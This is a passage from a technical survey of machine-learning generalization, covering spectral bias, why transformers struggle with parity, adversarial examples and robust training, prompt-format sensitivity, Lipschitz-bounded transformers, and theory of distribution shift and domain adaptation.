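Suppose $\lambda=1$ in one direction and $\lambda=0.01$ in another. At $t=5$, 0.7 percent of the initial error remains in the first direction and 95 percent remains in the second. The error in the second direction takes until $t=500$ to shrink to 0.7 percent.

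Low frequencies have the large eigenvalues because the kernel is usually largest for similar inputs. Correcting the error on one example therefore moves the outputs for nearby examples in the same direction. These corrections reinforce each other when the errors on neighbouring examples have the same sign, and mostly cancel when the signs alternate.

How quickly the eigenvalues fall with frequency depends on the activation function, the nonlinear rule that each layer applies. According to Ghosh and colleagues, they fall polynomially for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and exponentially for infinitely differentiable functions such as the hyperbolic tangent. For example, if $\lambda_k$ is $k^{-2}$ in one network and $e^{-k}$ in another, learning frequency 10 takes 100 times as long as learning frequency 1 in the first network and about 8,000 times as long in the second.

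The same approximation predicts which function training ends with. Among all functions that fit the examples, gradient descent converges to the one with the smallest norm

$$\|f\|^2=\sum_k\frac{\hat f_k^{\,2}}{\lambda_k},$$

where $\hat f_k$ is the function's component along direction $k$. A component with a small eigenvalue adds a lot to the norm, so the chosen function contains no more rapid variation than the examples require.

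Ghosh and colleagues relied on this tendency to find correlation functions, which describe how fluctuations at different points are related, in physical theories of systems such as materials at a phase transition. They trained small networks to satisfy an equation that links a function's value at $z$ to its value at $1-z$, and supplied the function's leading behaviour near zero and its value at a single point. Infinitely many functions meet these conditions, yet the networks repeatedly came within a few percent of the known physical answer. ReLU networks gave less smooth and less accurate results.

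The researchers conclude that the physical functions are the smoothest ones that meet the conditions, but their own checks only partly support this. They altered one physical function in ways that preserved the conditions and compared the versions using two measures of smoothness. The original was the smoothest by one measure, but an altered version was smoother by the other, with a score of 2.04 compared with the original's 2.27.

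The kernel approximation also leaves out changes in the network's representation, because it assumes that the kernel stays fixed. The transformer that learned modular addition changed its representation of the numbers during training, which made the target smooth.

### Whether the bias is in the network or the data

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the nonlinear rules matter in a transformer. They replaced the rules with adjustable curves, tuned the curves for one task, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch. When the task was adding four-digit numbers, the new networks learned it in between a third and half as many steps as a standard transformer. But few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many of the tuned networks did worse than the standard design. The gains on English text and computer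 code were small but transferred much better between datasets. The standard transformer's bias therefore seems to suit language better than arithmetic.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, raise the possibility that networks have no preference for simplicity itself. Networks might just learn the most frequent patterns first, and simple patterns might be frequent because of nature or the way people collect data. Language models, for example, first match the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of triples. Either a preference for simplicity or a tendency to learn frequent patterns first would explain this order.

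Experiments without natural data can separate the two. Bhattamishra and colleagues measured the average sensitivity, divided by string length, of untrained transformers with random weights. A uniformly random Boolean function scores about one half. With each weight drawn uniformly between −10 and 10, the transformers' scores clustered near zero. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one element at a time, scored higher but still below one half. With the random weights practitioners normally use, both types scored low.

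As the networks trained on the 1,000 randomly labelled strings, their sensitivity started low and rose gradually, and the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Random labels contain no frequent simple pattern, so at least part of the bias toward low sensitivity must come from the networks. For language, frequency in the data may still explain much of the order in which networks learn patterns.

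### Why transformers struggle with parity

Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, and transformers are notoriously bad at learning it, even though some transformer weights compute it. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) attribute this difficulty to the shape of the loss around those weights.

A transformer combines information from different positions by attention, which takes a weighted average. If the average covers $n$ bits, a single bit typically contributes only about $1/n$ of it. For one flipped bit to reverse the output, a later step must amplify the small change it makes to the average. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides a list of numbers by their standard deviation, which makes small differences large if the standard deviation is very close to zero. But a small random change to the weights usually moves the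 standard deviation away from zero, which removes most of the amplification.

The theorem measures this fragility by the average squared change in the output when the weights move a short distance in a random direction:

$$S=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big[(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-f_\theta(x))^2\big].$$

For a transformer $f$ with outputs 1 and −1 that is wide relative to its depth, $S$ is at least about $\mathrm{as}(f)/n$ for long enough inputs, however small the distance $\rho$. The bound also contains a correction that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity, $\mathrm{as}(f)/n=1$, so on long enough inputs a tiny change in the weights produces an average squared error of about 1, which is no better than always answering 0. For majority, $\mathrm{as}(f)/n$ shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, so the theorem doesn't imply that tiny weight changes cause large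 errors.

The good settings for parity therefore lie in a sharp minimum, a low point of the loss with steep sides, but gradient descent tends to find flatter minima. The theorem also explains why a transformer that has learned parity on short strings usually fails on longer ones. Even if some weights work at every length, a slight deviation from them causes errors on sufficiently long strings.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The measured sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower, and barely rose, for three other functions: majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. In another experiment they labelled all 1,024 strings of ten bits at random and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of them. The trained networks' labels for the full set had a lower average sensitivity than the original labels. The difference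 was largest with the fewest training examples, which constrained the network least. The preference for smoothness could not improve predictions on the unseen strings, because their labels were random.

A scratchpad removes the difficulty. The network writes down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on until it reaches the answer. Each new entry depends on only two values, the previous entry and the next bit, so each step has low sensitivity however long the string is. With a scratchpad, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. The drawback is that the number of steps grows with the length of the input. LSTMs learn parity easily, probably because they also carry a running state from one bit to the next.

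The theorem applies only in the limit of very long inputs, to functions with a single output, and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other. In most language models, positions attend only to earlier ones. The theorem also describes the loss near a solution rather than the path training takes.

### A prediction that fails at practical lengths

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) replaces average sensitivity with the full sensitivity profile, which counts how many strings have each sensitivity. It focuses on strings with sensitivity zero, whose output stays the same no matter which single bit you flip. Majority has a huge number of these, because most long strings are more than one vote away from a tie. Parity has none, and neither does the function that returns the first bit. That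 function's average sensitivity is only 1, but flipping the first bit always changes its output.

They prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many such strings once the inputs are long enough. With width $D$ and $M$ layers, the number of strings of length $N$ with sensitivity zero is at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2M}-5}.$$

A uniformly random Boolean function has, on average, only one such string, and about 37 percent of these functions have none. The result therefore reflects a bias of transformers rather than an abundance of insensitive functions. It also implies that transformers with random weights almost never compute parity or the first-bit function on long inputs. Kövér and colleagues call both functions provably unlearnable when inputs are long enough.

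In their own experiments, however, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to long enough strings and does not specify how long that is. In a rough calculation, the formula gives about $N^{59}$ for a width of 4,096 and 32 layers, the dimensions of one well-known language model. This exceeds $2^N$, the total number of strings, until $N$ is about 530, so the bound cannot hold for shorter strings.

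The theorem assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact standard deviation, but standard software adds a small positive constant to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, Kövér and colleagues prove the stronger result that, on long enough inputs, no transformer can separate the two answers of any non-constant function by a fixed margin. Those functions include majority, which their transformers also learned. "Unlearnable" is also a strong word for a theorem about random weights, because training does not choose weights at random, although Kövér and colleagues cite work connecting random weights to learnability.

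The theory correctly predicts that parity is hard for transformers, which failed to learn it in experiments. For functions of low average sensitivity, experiments are a better guide than the theory's limits.

### Parity with noise and more data

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, compared transformers with plain layered networks on a version of parity in which only half the bits matter and the network must find out which half. In some experiments he also gave a fraction of the training examples the wrong label.

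The transformers did better than the plain networks when labels were wrong, but worse when strings were long. Bhattamishra and colleagues had similarly found that transformers learned functions of a few bits almost perfectly when 10 percent of the labels were wrong, while LSTMs also fitted the errors. A strong bias toward simple functions explains both parts of Paren's result, because memorising scattered errors and computing a large parity both require complicated functions.

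More data sometimes made the transformers worse. This table gives their accuracy, in percent, on training and test examples without noise. One set of runs always lasted 10,000 training steps. In the others, the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of examples.

| Training examples | 18 bits, fixed steps (train / test) | 18 bits, scaled steps (train / test) | 22 bits, scaled steps (train / test) |
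|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 | 83.1 / 49.5 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 | 82.2 / 50.6 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 | 90.4 / 59.7 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 | 87.6 / 60.0 |
| 240,000 | – | 100 / 100 | 77.1 / 70.2 |

With a fixed number of training steps, the transformer memorised 2,400 examples but did little better than chance on new strings, and it could not fit a training set of 80,000. Training for more steps solved this for 18-bit strings, so the network could learn the task but had trained too slowly. For 22-bit strings, though, training accuracy was lower with 240,000 examples than with 24,000, despite ten times as many steps. Learning theory gives no reason for extra i.i.d. examples to make a problem harder, but its guarantees concern how much information the examples contain, and a training algorithm may still be slow to use it.

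Paren warns against using the comparison to rank the two types of network. His transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the plain networks of the same nominal width, and he trained the two types with different learning rates and regularisation. All the networks were small by current standards.

### Adversarial examples

Image classifiers often have the opposite problem and are far too sensitive. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed a photograph of a panda by an amount invisible to people. An image classifier labelled the original a panda with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence.

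They explained this by adding up many tiny changes. Suppose a classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$ from $d$ pixel values. Moving every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of the sign of its weight changes the score by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|=\varepsilon\,m\,d,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If the directions are random instead, the changes mostly cancel. For weights of equal size, the total is then only about $\varepsilon m\sqrt d$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the deliberate change has about 390 times the effect of random noise of the same size. Networks are not linear, but over short distances many of them are close to it, and an attacker can find the direction for each pixel from the gradient of the loss.

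This shows why random noise is a poor test of a classifier's smoothness, but it may not fully explain the errors. Tanay and Griffin objected in 2016 that the score of an ordinary picture can also grow in proportion to $d$. If it does, adding pixels doesn't increase the attack's effect relative to the score. Whether a small change can reverse the label then depends on where the classifier's boundary lies relative to the data, which high dimension alone does not determine.

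Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the fragile patterns are often genuinely useful for prediction. They tested this as follows:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until a trained network classifies it as a cat. To a person it still shows a dog.
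3. Label it "cat". Do the same for the whole training set, so that nearly every label looks wrong to a person.
4. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10 the new network reached 63 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It could only have learned this from the small alterations, so they must contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs. This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, since both have learned the same patterns from similar data. The explanation does not cover every adversarial example, because Nakkiran showed in a 2019 reply that one can construct some from whose alterations a new network learns nothing useful.

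On this account, a network can generalise well under i.i.d. sampling because it uses fragile patterns. Using any pattern that predicts the label improves test accuracy, even if a small change to the input can destroy the pattern.

### The number of parameters a smooth fit needs

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave another reason for excessive sensitivity. If a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy labels in $d$ dimensions more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

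$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The theorem concerns inputs that are spread out roughly like points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. The argument, in outline, has three steps:

1. On such a sphere, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ is within a small distance of its average almost everywhere. The probability that it deviates by a fixed amount at a random point is about $e^{-cd/L^2}$, for some constant $c$.
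2. Fitting noise requires such deviations at a fixed share of the $n$ points. For any one function, the probability of this is about $e^{-cnd/L^2}$, with a different constant.
3. A network with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^{p}$ meaningfully different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which means that $L$ is at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

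CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of $d = 3{,}072$ values each. Matching one number per image takes about 50,000 parameters, but at that size the lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is about 55. Reducing the bound to 1 takes about 150 million parameters, so fitting the data smoothly may require $d$ times as many parameters as fitting it at all.

These figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Real photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere, and if $d$ were an intrinsic dimension of 20, a million parameters would be enough. The theorem is also only a lower bound. A large network can be smooth, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find a smooth solution. Zhang and colleagues' networks had more parameters than training images, and ordinary training leaves such networks highly vulnerable to adversarial examples.

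### Training for robustness, and overdoing it

The most common defence is adversarial training. Instead of minimising the loss on the training images themselves, it minimises the loss on the worst nearby images:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The condition on $\delta$ limits the change in each pixel value to $\varepsilon$. Each training step first searches for the change that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image.

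The usual test on CIFAR-10 applies several strong attacks to each image, which can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. Ordinary networks score about 95 percent on unaltered images and close to zero under attack. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74 percent under attack, and about 94 percent on unaltered images, by scaling up the network and its training data. From the trend across their experiments, they predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90 percent with further scaling. They estimated that people would also score about 90 percent, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

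Overlap between the classes does not explain the remaining errors. Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, compared CIFAR-10 images from different classes and found that any two differ in at least one pixel value by at least 0.21 of the pixel range, whereas the permitted change is about 0.03. A classifier that is both accurate and locally smooth on these images therefore exists, but the training images do not determine it, and current methods fail to find it. The measurement covers only images in the dataset, so some altered images could still be ambiguous.

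Training a network to keep its predictions constant under too wide a range of changes also causes mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, changed handwritten digits slightly so that people saw them as different digits. Networks trained to resist small changes often kept the old label. For some of these networks, a proof guaranteed that no change within the permitted range could alter the prediction, so a network that labeled the original digit correctly was certain to mislabel the changed one.

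Tests on handwritten digits often let each pixel change by 0.3 or 0.4 of the pixel range, much more than tests on photographs do. At 0.5, no network can meet the requirement, because every image can be turned into the same uniform grey, which can't be labelled as every digit at once. Any fixed radius has a similar problem wherever the true label changes within it, just as counting differing words treats "safe" and "not safe" as nearly the same sentence. Tramèr and colleagues found that defences against changes that leave the true label the same made networks more likely to miss changes that alter it.

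### Rewording a prompt

Small differences in how a question is presented can change a language model's answer, even when the question's meaning stays the same and the answer should too. Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators, spacing and capital letters. LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on the same task differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This was an extreme case, and the model is now old.

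More recent measurements suggest that part of the effect comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua et al., 2025) tested seven language models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates. Many evaluations accept only an exact form of words, or compare the probabilities that a model assigns to fixed answers. When another language model instead judged whether each answer was correct, accuracy varied much less between templates, and the ranking of the models became more consistent. Under strict matching, a template can lower a model's score by changing only how the model phrases a correct answer.

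Rewording questions can still affect results even with better scoring. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi et al., 2025) paraphrased all the questions in six benchmarks and tested 34 models. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly. The drop may be partly due to contamination, if models saw the original wording in training. Some paraphrases may also have been less clear than the original questions.

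Average scores can also hide sensitivity. If a paraphrase turns 10 percent of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 10 percent from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though one answer in five has changed. Measuring smoothness therefore requires comparing the model's answers question by question.

### Transformers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant

A different approach builds the limit on sensitivity into the network. Multiplying by a matrix can stretch the difference between two inputs by at most the matrix's spectral norm, so the product of these norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a plain ReLU network. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) kept the norms below a chosen limit throughout training, for example by shrinking any singular values that were too large after each step.

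They first compared two plain networks on CIFAR-10, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both had about 45 percent accuracy on unaltered images, but the network with the lower bound was less confident on them. As the researchers increased the size of adversarial changes, that network kept more of its accuracy and its confidence fell more slowly.

Transformers are harder to constrain because standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. It multiplies functions of the input together, so its output can change more and more steeply as the inputs grow. Newhouse and colleagues therefore modified the attention and the way each layer adds its result to the previous one, and removed layer normalisation. A small transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 correctly predicted the next token in Shakespeare's text 60 percent of the time. On internet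 text, a network with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 reached 21 percent accuracy, compared with 39.4 percent for an unconstrained baseline. Matching the baseline required letting the bound rise to $10^{264}$.

A Lipschitz bound of $10^{264}$ guarantees nothing in practice, but it does not mean that the network is highly sensitive to changes in its input. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, because the bound is calculated as if every operation stretched a difference as much as it can. If each of 100 successive operations can at most double a difference, the bound is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, even if no difference between real inputs doubles at every step. Computing the exact constant of a large network is infeasible. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in this network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

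## What can be guaranteed when the distribution changes

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and a second hospital starts using it. Let $p$ be the distribution of X-rays and diagnoses at the first hospital and $q$ the distribution at the second. The hold-out bound limits the error in estimating $R_p$, the risk at the first hospital, but patients at the second are affected by $R_q$, the risk there. Any guarantee about $R_q$ has to assume that something is the same at both hospitals.

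### Four kinds of shift

A joint distribution can be factored in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The first three kinds of shift below differ in which factor changes. For the fourth, subpopulation shift, the table follows *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022).

| Shift | What stays fixed | What changes | Example at the second hospital |
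|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | $p(y\mid x)$ | $p(x)$ | Patients are older, but a given X-ray means the same as before |
| Label | $p(x\mid y)$ | $p(y)$ | Pneumonia is more common, but its effect on X-rays is the same |
| Concept | Possibly $p(x)$ | $p(y\mid x)$ | Doctors diagnose pneumonia from fainter shadows |
| Subpopulation | The distribution within each group | The size of each group | More patients come from intensive care |

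Label shift also changes how likely a positive prediction is to be correct. Suppose the classifier flags 90 percent of patients with pneumonia and 20 percent of those without it. If 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, a flagged patient has it with probability $0.09/0.27$, or one in three. If 30 percent have it, the probability rises to $0.27/0.41$, or about two in three.

The second hospital can correct for this without diagnosing anyone. If a share $\pi$ of its patients have pneumonia, the classifier flags a share $0.2+0.7\pi$ of all its patients, so if it flags 41 percent, $\pi$ must be 30 percent. Lipton, Wang and Smola generalized this method in 2018. It relies on the rates of 90 and 20 percent being the same at both hospitals, as label shift assumes.

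The categories overlap. If the input shows which group a patient belongs to, subpopulation shift is a case of covariate shift. If it does not, $p(y\mid x)$ can change even though the distribution within each group stays the same, because the same X-ray may now more often come from a high-risk patient.

### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, data from the first hospital can still give an unbiased estimate of the risk at the second. Shimodaira analysed the method in 2000. It weights each example by how much more common its input is under the new distribution, $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$:

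$$R_q(f)=\int q(x)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\int p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]\,dx=\mathbb{E}_p\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]$ is the average loss on patients with X-ray $x$. It is the same at both hospitals because $p(y\mid x)$ is.

Suppose the first hospital has a test set of 9,000 outpatients and 1,000 intensive-care patients, and the second hospital has 10 percent outpatients and 90 percent intensive-care patients. Each outpatient in the test set gets a weight of $0.1/0.9=1/9$ and each intensive-care patient a weight of $0.9/0.1=9$. If the classifier is wrong about 2 percent of outpatients and 20 percent of intensive-care patients, its error rate is 3.8 percent at the first hospital and 18.2 percent at the second. The weighted average error on the first hospital's test set is $0.9\cdot\tfrac19\cdot0.02+0.1\cdot9\cdot0.2=0.182$, which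 equals the error rate at the second.

The estimate is less precise than 10,000 examples would suggest, because it depends mostly on 1,000 of them. The effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{9{,}000/81+1{,}000\cdot81}\approx1{,}233,$$

and the 95 percent margin from Hoeffding's inequality grows from 1.4 to 3.9 percentage points.

Even if the hospital doesn't know the new proportions, it knows that the error rate cannot exceed the worst group's 20 percent, because the error rate of any mixture of the two groups is a weighted average of 2 and 20 percent. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) trains a model to minimise the loss on the worst group.

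### Missing support and large weights

The weight $q(x)/p(x)$ is undefined where $p(x)=0$. If 5 percent of the second hospital's patients are children and the first hospital treats only adults, reweighting the adults cannot give the error rate on children. The weighted average includes only the adults' contribution to the second hospital's error rate, so the true error rate can be up to 5 percentage points higher.

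Even when the supports are the same, the weights can become too large to be useful. Suppose the input consists of 100 independent measurements, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of each moves by 0.3. For one measurement, the average squared weight is $e^{0.09}\approx1.09$, so the shift reduces the effective sample size by less than a tenth. For all 100, it is $e^{9}\approx8{,}100$, so 10,000 examples give an effective sample size of about one.

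The hospitals also have to estimate the weights, since they don't know $p$ and $q$. They can train another classifier to predict which hospital an X-ray came from, using equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives X-ray $x$ a probability $c(x)$ of coming from the second hospital, the estimated weight is $c(x)/(1-c(x))$. When the two hospitals' X-rays are easy to tell apart, the estimated weights are close to zero or very large.

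### Weighting the training loss of a network

Importance weights can also go into the training loss, where they change the result if the model can only fit some inputs better by fitting others worse. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve has to be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. The weights are less necessary if the model can represent the true $p(y\mid x)$. As Tian (2024) explains in *Lecture 3*, the correct parameters then minimise the expected log loss at every input separately, so they are the best choice for any distribution of inputs.

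Large networks can usually fit every training label, so training doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how much weighting affects such networks. They trained convolutional networks to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear effect. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, but this took over 100 passes, and practitioners usually stop after three or four.

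One can see why by writing $m$ for an example's margin, the amount by which the network's score favours the correct label. Once $m$ is large, the usual cross-entropy loss is about $e^{-m}$. An importance weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)},$$

so a weight of 256 has the same effect as subtracting $\ln256\approx5.5$ from the margin. After the network has fitted every label, gradient descent can keep lowering the loss by making all the scores larger, and a fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. For linear classifiers on data they can separate, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that training converges to the boundary with the largest margin whatever the weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and extra copies do not move that boundary.

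Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, restored some of the effect of reweighting, but the size of that effect depended on the strength of the penalty. Discarding examples from one class did have a lasting effect. That changes which points the network has to fit, whereas reweighting only changes how much each point counts.

Zhai and colleagues extended the theory to squared loss and to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. In a linear model with more parameters than examples, every training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels, so every weighting that reaches zero training loss ends at the same solution. Zhai and colleagues proved a similar result for very wide networks. Regularisation changes the outcome only if it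 is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, instead blame the exponential tail of the loss. They replace it with one that falls as $1/m^\alpha$, for which

$$\frac{w}{m^\alpha}=\frac{1}{\big(m/w^{1/\alpha}\big)^\alpha}.$$

With the new loss, the weight divides the margin by a constant factor, which still matters when the scores are large. In a linear problem with one rare class, the error can provably approach zero with this loss and suitable weights, while the largest-margin classifier can have an error of at least one in eight. The weights must be close to the cube of the usual ones, so a class that is ten times rarer needs a weight of about 1,000.

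In experiments on unbalanced sets of animal and face photographs, the new loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points. Weighting also worked with the standard loss when training was stopped early, and discarding examples from the larger groups was a strong alternative. The results therefore show only that weighting has no lasting effect under particular losses and long training. Weights can still be used to estimate a trained network's risk on held-out data.

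### The Ben-David bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound that does not require $p(y\mid x)$ to stay fixed. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. Under zero-one loss, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

$$R_q(h)\le R_p(h)+D(p,q)+\lambda .$$

The first term is the error rate at the first hospital, which a test set there can estimate.

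The second measures how differently the two hospitals' inputs can affect classifiers in $H$. Take two classifiers $h$ and $h'$ and compare how often they disagree at each hospital. $D(p,q)$ is the largest difference over all pairs:

$$D(p,q)=\sup_{h,h'\in H}\big|\Pr_q[h(x)\ne h'(x)]-\Pr_p[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\big| .$$

It does not depend on the diagnoses, so large enough samples of unlabelled X-rays are sufficient to estimate it if $H$ has a finite VC dimension.

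The third term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_p(h)+R_q(h)$ that any single classifier in $H$ achieves. If it is large, no classifier in $H$ does well at both hospitals.

The proof compares $h$ with the classifier $h^*$ that achieves $\lambda$:

1. If $h$ is wrong, then either $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree, so $R_q(h)\le R_q(h^*)+\Pr_q[h\ne h^*]$.
2. By the definition of $D$, $\Pr_q[h\ne h^*]\le\Pr_p[h\ne h^*]+D(p,q)$.
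3. When $h$ and $h^*$ disagree, one of them is wrong, so $\Pr_p[h\ne h^*]\le R_p(h)+R_p(h^*)$. Adding the three inequalities gives the bound.

Suppose a simpler test diagnoses a disease from one blood marker, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at the first hospital and between 0.2 and 1.2 at the second. At both, patients are ill exactly when the marker exceeds 0.5, and $H$ contains all classifiers that apply a single threshold. Two thresholds disagree on the interval between them, and the probability of that interval differs between the hospitals by at most 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 makes no errors at either hospital, so $\lambda=0$. A threshold of 0.51 has an error of 1 percent at the first hospital, so the bound guarantees an error of at most 21 percent at the second, where the actual error is also 1 percent.

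For large networks, the bound can be too loose to be useful. Suppose every X-ray has the hospital's name printed in a corner. One network could always answer "healthy", and another could answer "pneumonia" exactly when it detects the second hospital's name. These networks agree on every X-ray from the first hospital but on none from the second, so $D=1$, and the bound guarantees only that the error rate is at most 100 percent. The bound is this loose even if the trained network ignores the printed name and works equally well at both hospitals.

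Estimating $D$ from samples doesn't solve this. A network that can fit random labels can also memorise which sample each X-ray came from. The estimate can therefore be 1 even if both samples come from the same hospital.

Training a representation in which the hospitals look alike can reduce $D$. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* shows by counterexample that a small $D$ and a low error at the first hospital do not guarantee a low error at the second. For example, suppose the representation is a single number, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at both hospitals. If patients with pneumonia are in the upper half at the first hospital and the lower half at the second, then $D=0$ and a classifier can be perfect at the first hospital, but it will be wrong about every patient at the second. The term $\lambda$ accounts for this error. It equals 1 here, but nobody can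 estimate it without diagnoses from the second hospital.

### Why some relation has to be assumed

Suppose no X-ray can occur at both hospitals. Then, by the no-free-lunch argument, any classifier's error rate at the second hospital, averaged over all possible labelling rules there, is one half. This holds even if we know the correct diagnosis for every X-ray that can occur at the first hospital and have unlimited unlabelled X-rays from the second.

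All these rules are consistent with covariate shift, because $p(y\mid x)$ cannot differ between hospitals for an X-ray that occurs at only one of them. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, call this assumption "rather weak" for a related reason. They considered three conditions: the inputs have similar distributions, some available classifier does well on both, and $p(y\mid x)$ stays fixed. They proved that if either of the first two is dropped, the other two cannot guarantee success for any algorithm that sees no labels from the new distribution.

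They also proved that reweighting can greatly improve the result on one task and make it much worse on another, even though the data available for training look the same. By the identity behind importance weighting, this cannot happen if the supports overlap and the weighted sample is large enough. But a finite sample may not show whether these conditions hold.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, show that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. This is partly because even large samples may have no inputs in common. If there are a trillion equally likely inputs, two samples of 100,000 share 0.01 inputs on average. Most of the required examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which are usually cheaper to collect.

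Smoothness can provide the missing relation. Suppose the labelling rule is the same at both hospitals and the loss, as a function of the input, has Lipschitz constant $K$. Pair each patient at the first hospital with one at the second so that the average distance $W$ between their inputs is as small as possible. Each pair's losses differ by at most $K$ times their distance, so

$$|R_q(f)-R_p(f)|\le K\,W .$$

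This bound holds even when the supports don't overlap, but $W$ can be large for images. If a new scanner raises each of an image's 150,528 pixel values by 0.01, the image moves a straight-line distance of about 3.9. With $K=1$ and losses between 0 and 1, a shift this large makes the bound useless, although a person would hardly notice the change.

### Looking for relationships that stay the same

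In his doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) argues that generalizing to a new distribution is impossible without assumptions, and looks for ones that are roughly true in practice but strong enough to help. The method he developed with Bottou, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz uses labelled data from several environments, such as different hospitals, because a relationship that holds in all of them is more likely to hold in a new one.

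The motivation comes from causal reasoning. If some features cause the label through a mechanism that does not change, the probability of the label given those features stays the same when other parts of the system change. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, tries to find such features without knowing the causal structure. It splits the predictor into a representation $\phi$ and a classifier $v$ that uses it, and solves

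$$\min_{\phi,v}\sum_e R_e(v\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v\in\arg\min_{\bar v}R_e(\bar v\circ\phi)\ \text{for every } e,$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in training environment $e$. The same classifier has to be the best one in every environment, given the representation.

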